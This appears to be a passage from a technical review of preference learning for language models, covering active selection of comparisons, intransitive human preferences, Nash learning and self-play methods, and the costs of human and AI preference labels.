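The paper compared DEPO with ordinary online DPO and two other exploratory methods over three rounds, using an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. A reward model made all the comparisons. On new prompts from the training domain, DEPO beat the starting model 74.1 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for DPO and 73.2 per cent for POPO, the best competitor. Each figure had a reported uncertainty of about half a point, so DEPO's small lead over POPO could be partly due to chance.

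In a separate programming experiment, automatic tests decided which of two programs was better. DEPO solved 18.8 per cent of the medium-difficulty problems, compared with 14.5 per cent for DPO and 15.2 per cent for the best competitor. The study gave every method the same number of rounds and did not measure how many answers DEPO could save.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that active selection did not reliably achieve a higher win rate than random selection with the same number of labels. Each cycle of choosing questions and updating the model also took about 20 times as long with active selection. They trained four models with up to seven billion parameters on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, using judges that ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5.

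| Study | Comparison | Reported benefit | Source of new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Information-directed against offline training | More than ten times fewer labels | Simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| *Data-dependent Exploration* | DEPO against online DPO, with equal rounds | 1.6 points in win rate; label saving not measured | Reward model |
| Oh and colleagues | Active against random selection, with equal labels | No consistent gain in win rate | Reward models and GPT-5 |

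These results are compatible, partly because the baselines differ. Oh and colleagues compared two online methods, so fresh responses could not give either an advantage. The selection rules also differ. The method that Oh and colleagues tested first picks the prompts for which the model's responses are most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in the model's own implied scores. The model already clearly favors one response in those pairs, whereas Asghari and colleagues looked for pairs on which their reward heads disagreed. The negative result from Oh and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about selection by disagreement.

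Active selection sometimes protected a model from losing other abilities. With a weak judge, Oh and colleagues saw some policies win more than 90 per cent of comparisons while their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than ten points. In the harmlessness experiment with the two-billion-parameter Gemma model, average test accuracy under the weak judge fell by 12.4 points with random selection and by 0.4 with active selection. The random runs varied widely because a few collapsed. The stronger models showed much smaller differences, and with GPT-5 mini as the judge, active selection preserved more ability but won fewer comparisons.

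## How people compare: inconsistency, ties and disagreement

On the weak reading of the ranking assumption, people's answers all fit some ranking, apart from random mistakes. Psychologists have tested this claim since the 1950s, mostly by asking people to choose between gambles. Much less evidence comes from people comparing the behaviour of machines.

### Choices that run in a circle

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, aimed to produce preference cycles reliably, not to find out how common they are. He designed five gambles, a to e, each offering a prize with some probability and nothing otherwise. From a to e, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 and the probability of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24, both in equal steps. Cards gave the prize as a number but showed the probability only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to see.

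Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles in the series a to e and take the larger prize, but to take the better odds when comparing a with e. Anyone who does both prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

Tversky gave eighteen Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and kept the eight whose answers showed this tendency. They came back once a week for five weeks and answered each of the ten pairs 20 times, mixed with other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier choices. They could not call two gambles equal.

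Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity, the condition he tested, requires a student who usually chooses x over y and y over z to choose x over z at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated this condition, five of them by a margin that was statistically significant in Tversky's test. One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose e over a 85 per cent of the time.

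In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants scored on intellect, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again picked the students most likely to form cycles, 15 out of 36, and designed new applicants around their earlier answers. Their majority choices formed cycles in 30.7 per cent of triples, while the best-fitting transitive model predicted 19.9 per cent. Answering by coin toss would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples on average, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices across three pairs are cycles.

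None of these students had noticed that their choices formed cycles. One of them, shown his cycles, said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." When Tversky explained the rule that had probably produced them, the student called it a reasonable way to choose. The choices alone don't show whether a learner should follow them or the student's belief that his preferences shouldn't form cycles.

Tversky selected both the participants and the options, so his results are weak evidence of how often cycles occur elsewhere. Changing only the spacing between the probabilities made a large difference. Of 36 other students, 13 met his preliminary criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when the probabilities were further apart.

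### The dispute over noise

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that the corrected test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for only one of the eight students. More accurate methods later rejected it for three.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to weak stochastic transitivity itself. In their example, an academic adviser meets a student three times a week and always picks the closer of two places. On Mondays she teaches next to A, and the places rank A, B, C from nearest to farthest. On Wednesdays they rank B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over the term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her record violates weak stochastic transitivity, although every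 choice followed a consistent ranking.

If each choice comes from some ranking and only the ranking varies, the frequencies must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

For the adviser, the left-hand side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose x over y and y over z 90 per cent of the time, but x over z only 70 per cent, would score 1.1 and fail, even though their usual choices form no cycle. Tversky's most cyclical student scores 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15 on gambles a, c and e, though with only 20 answers per pair, chance could account for some of the excess over 1.

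Regenwetter and colleagues tested the inequality on many sets of human and animal choices and concluded that violations were about as common as their test would produce by chance, roughly 5 per cent. Ranyard and colleagues interpret the evidence differently. They review replications of Tversky's experiment. Earlier analyses of those replications found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for more than 20 per cent of participants, and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter.

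Response times are another way to separate noise from real cycles. People usually choose more slowly and make more mistakes when the options are nearly equal in value, so a cycle caused by noise should contain at least one slow choice. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, checked this in two existing datasets of choices between gambles. In one, participants violated weak stochastic transitivity on 20.6 per cent of possible cycles, and 54 per cent of those violations involved only choices that were fast for that person. In the other, the figures were 15.4 and 90 per cent.

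They then applied a stricter method, based on response times and choice frequencies, and concluded that a substantial share of the cycles cannot be explained by any model of transitive preferences plus noise. The method assumes that a fast choice reflects a clear preference, but people also choose fast when they rush through the questions without looking closely.

Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries around a mathematical paradox and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of answers. The paradox arises, for example, when lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. A has a five-in-nine chance of paying more than B, B has the same chance of paying more than C, and C has the same chance of paying more than A. A person who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore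 choose A over B, B over C and C over A, although all three pay 5 on average.

A low rate of cycles doesn't prove that people have a stable ranking. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that random procedures for choosing among three options can produce transitive answers with fairly high probability, and tossing a coin for each pair does so 75 per cent of the time.

### Four causes of a split vote

Suppose ten raters compare two runs of the tea-carrying robot, and five choose each run. At least four causes could produce this split, and the stored labels would be the same in every case.

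| Cause | How to recognise it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The same raters change their answers when asked again | More answers |
| The runs are incomparable for each rater | Raters say so if the form lets them, and a small improvement to one run doesn't settle the matter | Recording the gap instead of forcing a choice |
| Raters have different rankings | Each rater repeats their own answer | Separate models for different groups, or an explicit rule for combining them |
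| The question is too hard | Answers converge when raters get more time, information or expertise | Better information, or an easier question |

A small improvement to one trajectory can distinguish a tie from incomparability. If a rater finds a fast run that spills a little exactly as good as a slow, clean one, they should prefer the fast run once it is a second faster. If they can't weigh time against spillage at all, the same improvement may not produce a preference.

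Tversky's students had to choose, so options they found equal or couldn't compare would have appeared in his data as inconsistent answers. Many later studies let people decline, but "can't tell" answers still mix incomparable runs with runs that are too hard to judge. If raters split evenly between two runs, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their votes gives the runs equal scores, whatever the cause of the split. Equal scores are reasonable for a tie, but they misrepresent two groups of raters with strong opposing preferences.

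Agreement can also mislead. All ten raters may confidently prefer a response that contains a well-hidden error, and repeating the comparison will not reveal the mistake.

### Consistent people, cyclical majorities

Let three raters each judge the tea robot's runs on one criterion, using the rankings that earlier belonged to a single judge.

| Rater cares about | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
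| Speed | A | B | C |
| Spillage | B | C | A |
| Noise | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle. It has the same structure as the adviser's week, with three people in place of three days.

A reward model fitted to these raters' pooled answers depends on which pairs they compared. If they compared all three pairs equally often, A, B and C get the same score. If nobody compared C with A, the model ranks them A, B, C. If nobody compared A with B, it ranks them B, C, A.

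Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, without ties, scores can reproduce the majority's preferences if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also prove that if at least three raters draw their rankings at random from a broad family of distributions, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

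This is less damaging than it sounds, because a single cycle anywhere is enough to satisfy the theorem. If three raters rank three responses completely at random, their majority preferences form a cycle one time in 18. A hundred responses contain 161,700 triples, so about 9,000 of them should form cycles. At least one cycle is almost certain, but more than 94 per cent of triples still have a consistent majority order. Real raters also tend to agree that some responses are bad, which random rankings don't reflect.

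Cycles matter most when they involve the best responses, so Liu, Long and colleagues also study the probability that one response beats every other by majority. For three raters under their model, this probability falls roughly as 1/√n for n responses, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it. This result also describes a modelled population rather than a measured one.

### Cycle rates in preference data

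Large preference datasets are less informative about cycles in human preferences than their size suggests. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human judgements of long answers to questions. One of their sources, SHP-2, infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. It counts one comment as better than another if it was posted later and still has a higher score. Labels made by this rule can never form a cycle, because the preferred comment always has the higher score, even if voters comparing the same comments in pairs would produce one. The rule also leaves a pair unlabelled when the earlier comment has the higher score, so it produces a partial order.

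Recent measurements of cycles come from language models acting as judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports a transitivity violation rate of 10.8 per cent for a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, and 8.5 per cent when the model judged only how well responses followed instructions. A violation was any case where the judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C, which would include ties between A and C.

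These rates can't substitute for human ones, but they matter for the many experiments in which a language model supplies the labels. A judge can produce cycles only if it reads two responses together instead of scoring each one separately. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model's cycles may come from a mixture of several coherent rankings, much like the adviser's.

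Agreement between people is hard to compare across datasets because it depends on what they are judging. Jahan and colleagues asked five annotators only whether a piece of text was a question that needed a long answer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.65 in one round and 0.55 in another that used longer questions and a revised definition. Deciding which of two long answers is better leaves more room for taste, so there is little reason to expect unanimity.

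### Judging the decision instead of the reward

People can have consistent preferences that a learner still misreads. Most methods assume that raters compare clips by the sum of the rewards within them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have certain outcomes, a clip's regret is

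V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward an agent can still collect from a given state. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2. But the first ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, while the second ends seven steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With the logistic curve, the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time, and the summed-reward model predicts 50.

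Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a small amount that depended on the road. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". After removing the "can't tell" answers and participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

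On answers held back for testing, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. This means they typically gave the recorded answer a probability of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent. The regret model predicted better, but neither model predicted single answers well. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because even a perfect prediction of a tie has a loss of 0.69.

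The difference had more effect on how the learner drove. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With 181 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. The researchers had collected some of the clips solely to help the summed-reward model. Without those clips, it did worse than random driving.

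Knox and colleagues also prove that regret-based preferences identify the best policies, even without noise in the judge's choices. The proof assumes that the judge compares every possible pair of clips of a given length infinitely many times. Optimal clips have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked clips show exactly which actions are best in each state.

Summed reward fails this test in several situations, including the tea robot's problem, where a noiseless ranking of outcomes doesn't show which route is better. Suppose a safe action yields 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. Someone who judges clips by summed reward gives the same answers whether the prize is 9, which makes the safe action better, or 11, which makes the risky one better. Someone who judges by regret prefers both risky clips to the safe one when the prize is 11, and the safe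 clip to both risky ones when it is 9.

Those answers reveal the best action only because the judge has already worked it out. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model depends on people recognising optimal behaviour, which people are less likely to do without expertise. Their participants had learned the true rewards and practised the task, but people rating an unfamiliar robot or a difficult proof may not have.

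According to the same paper, the usual claim that a constant shift in reward is harmless holds for the scores of complete trajectories, but adding a constant to every step's reward can change which behavior is best if runs vary in length. For example, changing a reward of −1 per step to +1 would teach the robot to avoid the goal for as long as possible. Comparing equally long clips by summed reward can't reveal this error.

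All of this is consistent with the weak reading, because regret also gives every clip a number, so a judge who follows it still has a total preorder. The study shows that a learner can correctly assume that a ranking exists but still misidentify what it measures.

### A winner without a ranking

When preferences form a cycle, a learner needs a different definition of success. A von Neumann winner is a policy, usually a randomised one, that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) notes that this policy, also called the minimax winner, is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response.

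Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Let a policy choose them with probabilities a, b and c, and count a comparison of identical responses as half a win. Its win rates are

- against A: a/2 + c
- against B: a + b/2
- against C: b + c/2

These three win rates add up to 1.5, so they can all be at least 0.5 only if each is exactly 0.5. The only solution is a = b = c = 1/3. This also covers randomised opponents, because the win rate against a mixture is an average of these three.

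The von Neumann winner is less obvious when preferences are uneven. If A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 60 per cent and C beats A 70 per cent, it assigns A, B and C probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Although A has the most lopsided victory, C gets the highest probability because it beats A.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that such mixtures serve a divided population better than a reward model does. They describe three types of people choosing among three responses. Each type has one firm preference and is otherwise mostly indifferent, and the average preferences form a cycle. If one type makes up 32.3 per cent of the population and the others about 33.8 per cent each, a reward model scores one response slightly higher than the rest. A policy that maximises this score always gives that response, even though the response loses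 to one of the others 66 per cent of the time. The von Neumann winner gives all three almost equally often.

The contrast depends on maximising the reward with no drift penalty. In this example the fitted scores differ by only about 0.01 to 0.02. If the starting model gives the three responses equally often and the drift penalty has strength 0.1, standard RLHF gives them about 37, 33 and 30 per cent of the time. Randomising is also a crude way to respect disagreement, because each person gets a response at random. A system that identified which type of person was asking could do better.

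A von Neumann winner also ignores how strongly people prefer one result to another. Suppose the tea robot's risky route now succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A judge who makes no mistakes then prefers its result to the safe one in 60 per cent of comparisons, so the risky route wins, however bad a dropped cup is. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that the winner coincides with the reward-maximising policy whenever a reward explains the preferences. This is true if the learner can choose the best response to a prompt, but it can fail when chance affects the outcome, as in the tea robot example.

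### Self-play and Nash learning

The standard way to solve such a game is to train two policies against each other, which is often unstable. *A Minimaximalist Approach* proves that one is enough. A's lead over B is always B's deficit to A, so two identical players would make identical updates, and a single policy can play against itself. The resulting method, self-play preference optimization (SPO), works as follows:

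1. Run the current policy to produce a new trajectory.
2. Have a judge compare it with a queue of recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100.
3. Use its average result against the queue as its reward, divided equally among its steps.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, add the trajectory to the queue and drop the oldest one.

The theory guarantees that the average of all the policies approaches a von Neumann winner, but the latest policy may keep changing. In one simulated test, the judge compared the directions a four-legged robot had walked, and each direction lost to the one next to it. As training went on, the robot's final positions moved around a circle. In a simpler test with three groups of voters and three options, SPO found the right mixture of options almost exactly, while a reward model usually led to a single option.

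Munos and colleagues solve a version of the game with a penalty, of strength τ, for drifting from the starting model μ. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, plays against a blend of the current policy π and the starting model. At each step, with learning rate η,

blend(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ)

new π(y) ∝ blend(y) · exp(η · P(y beats the blend))

Responses that more often beat the blend gain probability. The latest policy itself converges, so developers don't have to store and average the old ones, which would take a lot of memory and computation for large language models. After T steps, the latest policy's KL divergence from the solution is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that the latest policy converges for a related algorithm, at a geometric rate in some cases. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to image generators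 and assumes that people judge only the finished image.

### Why these methods need current comparisons

In self-play, a trajectory's reward is its win rate against the current policy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper earns a high reward while the policy mostly plays rock, but only an average reward once the policy has moved to paper. A reward measured earlier may therefore be wrong now, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

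Comparisons remain valid after they are collected. If there were only three possible responses, a learner that knew the three pairwise probabilities could work out every future reward without asking for more comparisons. New labels become necessary because real policies keep producing trajectories that nobody has compared. Developers can either ask a judge to compare them or fit a preference model, which reads two responses and predicts which one people would prefer.

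If people made every comparison, labelling 1,000 trajectories would take 10,000 comparisons with a queue of 10 and 100,000 with a queue of 100. Raters could answer the questions about one trajectory in parallel, and a developer could collect several trajectories before each update. But the policy has to change between batches, and the guarantees assume many changes. With τ = 0.1, the Nash-MD bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 only after about 8,000 steps. The queue also works only when every run faces the same task. Each prompt is a different task for a language model, so the model has to write several responses to each one.

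With a fitted preference model, training does not have to wait for people's answers. People can label all the pairs in one batch beforehand, and the model then predicts as many comparisons as training requires. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the analysis of Munos and colleagues assumes such a model is already known. With this approach, human labels are collected offline while training uses new trajectories, as in standard RLHF.

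Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model is also less sensitive to a change of policy than a reward model. When preferences form a cycle, a reward model still has to give each response a single score, and those scores depend on which pairs were in the training data. An ideal preference model stores each pair's probability separately, so the choice of pairs doesn't distort it. They add that with limited data, its accuracy still depends on how many comparisons lie near the responses in question.

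The summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues shows the value of training against a current opponent. PaLM 2, a large language model, judged the finished policies. A policy trained to beat the fixed starting model beat it 94 per cent of the time, but won only 15 per cent of comparisons with a standard RLHF policy. Pure self-play won 49 per cent against the RLHF policy, and the best version of Nash-MD, whose opponent was mostly the current policy, won 60 per cent. Munos and colleagues don't claim that this makes their method superior, because they used different learned models for the two approaches and had not tuned the settings carefully.

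### When a single score is enough

Defenders of reward models can reply that rare cycles do little harm. Any ranking must contradict at least one of the three comparisons in each cyclical triple, so if 12 per cent of triples are cycles, it contradicts at least 4 per cent of all pairwise comparisons. The true figure may be higher, but a few per cent is small compared with ordinary noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when the scores of two responses differ by 0.9, a judge picks the worse one 29 per cent of the time.

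Cycles among mediocre responses may not affect the final policy. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built test data with four responses to each prompt, where one response beat the other three and those three formed a cycle. The researchers created the cycle artificially by changing which quality they compared from pair to pair. A ranking can put the best response first and get five of the six pairs right. Preference models that can represent cycles got all six right, but they improved only on comparisons among the three worse responses, which a good policy should avoid.

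In simulations with known preferences, neither SPO nor a reward model was better overall. When one true reward determined the answers, SPO matched or beat the reward model on standard control tasks, so abandoning the ranking did not hurt performance there. When some of the answers were randomly wrong, the reward model did noticeably better on several tasks, probably because fitting one function to many answers averages out the errors. The reward model clearly failed when the researchers built a cycle into the preferences. Programs supplied all the labels in these tests and could label new comparisons for both methods throughout training.

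Whether a single score is enough therefore depends on how often people's preferences form cycles among the best responses. To measure this, developers would need several raters to compare all three pairs in many sets of three strong responses. The same raters would also need to answer some questions twice, so that noise isn't mistaken for a cycle.

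## What human comparisons have cost in practice

A developer who wants 20,000 comparisons pays for more than 20,000 answers. Someone has to produce the behaviour and find people able to judge it. If collection is online, the developer also has to wait for answers before each update. For N comparisons collected in R rounds, the total is roughly

N × (pay + cost of producing the pair) + R × (cost of waiting + cost of retraining)

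Offline collection keeps R at one but may need a larger N than online collection, which uses a larger R to try to reduce N.

### Pay and reading time

Published estimates of the cost of one human comparison range from ten cents to about $1.55. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) calculated a cost of $1.30 to $1.55 by dividing the $60,000 or more that an earlier project had paid its crowdworkers by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples they produced. This probably overstates the price of a comparison alone, because the workers were red-teaming, which means they held conversations with a model and tried to draw harmful replies from it.

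*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to build reward models, puts the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked on the project for about nine months and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Several of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, so another team would pay more for the same work. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) uses an older estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 per human-annotated example.

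Most of this money pays for reading time. Five seconds may be enough to judge a short clip of a simulated robot, but text takes longer. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 items from a helpfulness dataset and 100 from a harmlessness dataset. They took 56 to 57 seconds per item on average, excluding long pauses. Explaining their reasoning aloud afterwards brought the total to about six minutes.

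Comparing long answers to hard questions takes several minutes, even when annotators don't explain their choice. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds to choose between two responses. Marking the good and bad passages as well took 36 seconds more, because they had already read both responses closely. Each marked fault also yielded an extra synthetic training pair, so one session produced 10.4 pairs on average instead of one. This cut the time per pair to less than a ninth, although ten pairs built from the same two responses carry less information than ten separate comparisons.

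### Expertise and the behaviour itself

Cheap raters may miss the errors that matter. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes an early Anthropic chatbot, crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, even though clicking on a link takes no expertise. Proofs and programs are harder to check, and the annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* encountered pairs that nobody without specialist training could judge. For these, the project used language models with search tools instead of hiring specialists.

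Specialists are also hard to get at short notice. Lambert says in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (January 2026 edition) that buyers have to book mathematical and coding work weeks ahead. A team that finds its model isn't ready can't simply postpone the collection.

The responses themselves cost almost nothing if a small language model writes them. Banerjee and colleagues generated more than 105,000 conversations, each ending in two candidate replies, for about $16 at commercial rates, or roughly a hundredth of a cent per pair. Collecting new behaviour from a robot or a hospital costs more.

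### Waiting and retraining

Raters who talk to a live model also spend time waiting for its replies. Anthropic's crowdworkers pointed out that one set of models, which wrote several replies and showed only the best ones, responded more slowly than the others. Anthropic raised the workers' pay to make up for the delay.

Collecting comparisons through a vendor is slower. Lambert describes a typical small contract as costing about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with one delivery a week. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks settling the instructions, and the buyer often throws out much of the data from those weeks. If the six deliveries are the same size and the first two are unusable, a price of $1.30 per comparison becomes $1.95 per comparison used in training.

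Retraining can be cheap compared with collecting human comparisons. *Balancing the Budget* reports fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a GPU rented for $1.75 an hour. That comes to about $0.0002 per example, although the paper gives a figure more than ten times lower. Full RLHF costs more because the model also has to write responses and a reward model has to score them. Asghari and colleagues call retraining everything from scratch at short intervals computationally onerous.

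### Three early collections

The best-documented large collections of human comparisons come from two papers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes a family of chatbots from Meta.

| System | Comparisons | Who made them | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses to each of 33,000 prompts | About 40 contractors hired through Upwork and Scale AI | Mostly responses from models before reinforcement learning, with some from later ones |
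| Anthropic's assistant | About 162,000 | US crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Two stages with fixed models, then roughly weekly model updates for about five weeks |
| Llama 2 | 1,418,091 | Annotators who also wrote the prompts | 14 weekly batches, with five successive RLHF versions |

The InstructGPT rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many responses each ranking includes. Pairs from the same ranking overlap so much that the reward model overfitted when OpenAI mixed all the pairs together and treated them as independent.

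Only about 22,000 of Anthropic's comparisons came from the weekly phase, or about 4,400 a week. Meta collected about 100,000 a week, and its comparisons were longer, averaging about 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 250 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Repeating Meta's collection at $1.30 per comparison would cost about $1.8 million.

None of the three resembles the continuous updating in Asghari and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic and Meta collected new comparisons from their raters about once a week. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta also collected comparisons about images about weekly, and that it changed the pool of models supplying the responses each week.

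### What training rests on now

Developers of the latest models don't disclose how much of their training relies on human comparisons, and Lambert calls the balance between human and AI preference data unknown. Instead of a person, an AI judge can choose between two responses, or score one against a rubric, a written list of criteria for that prompt. A program can check whether a mathematical answer is right, or whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g.

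Cheap AI labels became practical only when models were good enough to judge. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, places that threshold at about GPT-4's ability and says that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 were too unreliable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* now describes synthetic data as necessary for the best performance. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people verified fewer than 500,000 preference pairs, and automatic methods selected or corrected tens of millions more.

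Human judgements are still the main training signal for some products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Comparisons by trained annotators were the primary reward. The team went through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, about one every six weeks. There is no correct answer to measure an engaging conversation against, so automatic checks can't replace these comparisons.

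Money spent on people has also moved to other work. Lambert names writing prompts and setting very difficult tasks as the other main uses of human data. ddkang argues in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that all this human data probably costs more than the computing for a final training run. ddkang leaves out the cost of building data centres and of the research before that run. Companies also pay for comparisons to test finished models. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that Arena, which ranks chatbots publicly by users' votes, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within eight months of starting to sell such tests.

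### A budget for two ways of collecting

Suppose that the tenfold saving Asghari and colleagues measured with a simulated judge would also hold with real raters, and that each comparison costs $1.30 and takes a rater 57 seconds.

| | One offline batch | Online, in batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Rounds | 1 | 313 |
| Pay | $260,000 | $26,000 |
| Rating time | 3,170 hours | 317 hours |

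Online collection saves $234,000 in pay and adds 312 rounds, so it is cheaper as long as each extra round costs less than $750. If the main expense is GPUs standing idle at the $1.75 an hour quoted in *Balancing the Budget*, more GPUs would use up the saving in a shorter wait.

| Idle GPUs | Cost per hour | Wait per round that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $14 | 54 hours |
| 64 | $112 | 6.7 hours |
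| 512 | $896 | 50 minutes |

The result is sensitive to the price of a comparison. At $0.50 per comparison, each extra round can cost at most $288, and 64 GPUs can sit idle for at most 2.6 hours. The limit is higher with expert raters. If a comparison takes 419 seconds and the rater earns an illustrative $60 an hour, each comparison costs about $7, and each extra round can cost up to $4,000.

Time can limit a project more than money does. Twenty raters working full time would finish the offline batch in four weeks. They could answer an online batch of 64 questions in about four minutes, or all the online batches in 20 hours, but the model has to be updated between batches. If the rest of each round takes more than about 27 working minutes, online collection finishes later than offline collection. It would take more than a year at one round per working day, and six years at one round per week,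 the rate at Anthropic and Meta.

Periodic collection is a compromise between these schedules. Suppose, for illustration, that collecting eight large batches and retraining after each would halve the number of comparisons needed. This would save $130,000, so each of the seven extra rounds could cost up to $18,600 before the saving disappeared. That is about the price of leaving 64 GPUs idle for a week. The developer gives up part of the possible reduction in labels, but can use ordinary weekly deliveries and check each one before training on it.

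Developers can also avoid some of the waiting. Kaufmann and colleagues consider it essential to practical RLHF that the agent can keep learning while people answer. The policy trains against the latest reward model, and developers add new answers as they arrive. Raters therefore judge a slightly outdated policy, but this did little harm in the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues. Developers can also use the GPUs for other work between rounds, so that waiting delays the project but costs little money.

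### Using the same comparisons again

The budget assigns the whole cost of a dataset to one model, but a stored dataset can train many. If ten models use the 200,000 comparisons, each model's share is $26,000, the same as the cost of online labels for one model. A developer can also store online comparisons, but they may be less useful for other models because the method selected them to reduce one reward model's uncertainty.

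Old comparisons become less useful as models change. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses from a newer chatbot, so Meta collected fresh comparisons before each new round of tuning.

Nie and colleagues also collected new data for every version of their chatbot. After deploying one version, they gathered conversations with it, sent a selection to annotators and trained reward models before tuning the next. They also changed some of the questions for annotators, for instance when the chatbot gained the ability to generate images. Old labels may therefore not cover what developers now want to know.

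Comparisons gathered for another purpose can be nearly useless. When Meta tested two public reward models on its own helpfulness comparisons, the models matched the annotators' preferences 53 and 54 per cent of the time. Meta's own model reached only 63 per cent, but many of the pairs were close. Its accuracy rose to 81 per cent on pairs where annotators had called one response significantly better.

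Old data can still be worth keeping. Meta kept public datasets in its training mixture because it saw no harm from them and thought they might help the reward model to generalise. It trained the third RLHF version of Llama 2 only on responses from the second, and the model became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed the problem by training later versions on the best responses from all earlier rounds.

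### Labels from AI judges

Banerjee and colleagues paid about one cent for each synthetic comparison of helpfulness and two cents for each synthetic comparison of summaries. A human comparison at $1.30 costs about 130 times as much as the helpfulness comparison and 70 times as much as the summary comparison. Nearly all the money went on judging, because a model with 32 billion parameters judged every pair 32 times. Judging each pair once would cut the cost of a helpfulness comparison to about a twentieth of a cent, and a human comparison would then cost nearly 3,000 times as much. *Balancing the Budget* puts the price of an AI label between a tenth of a cent and one cent.

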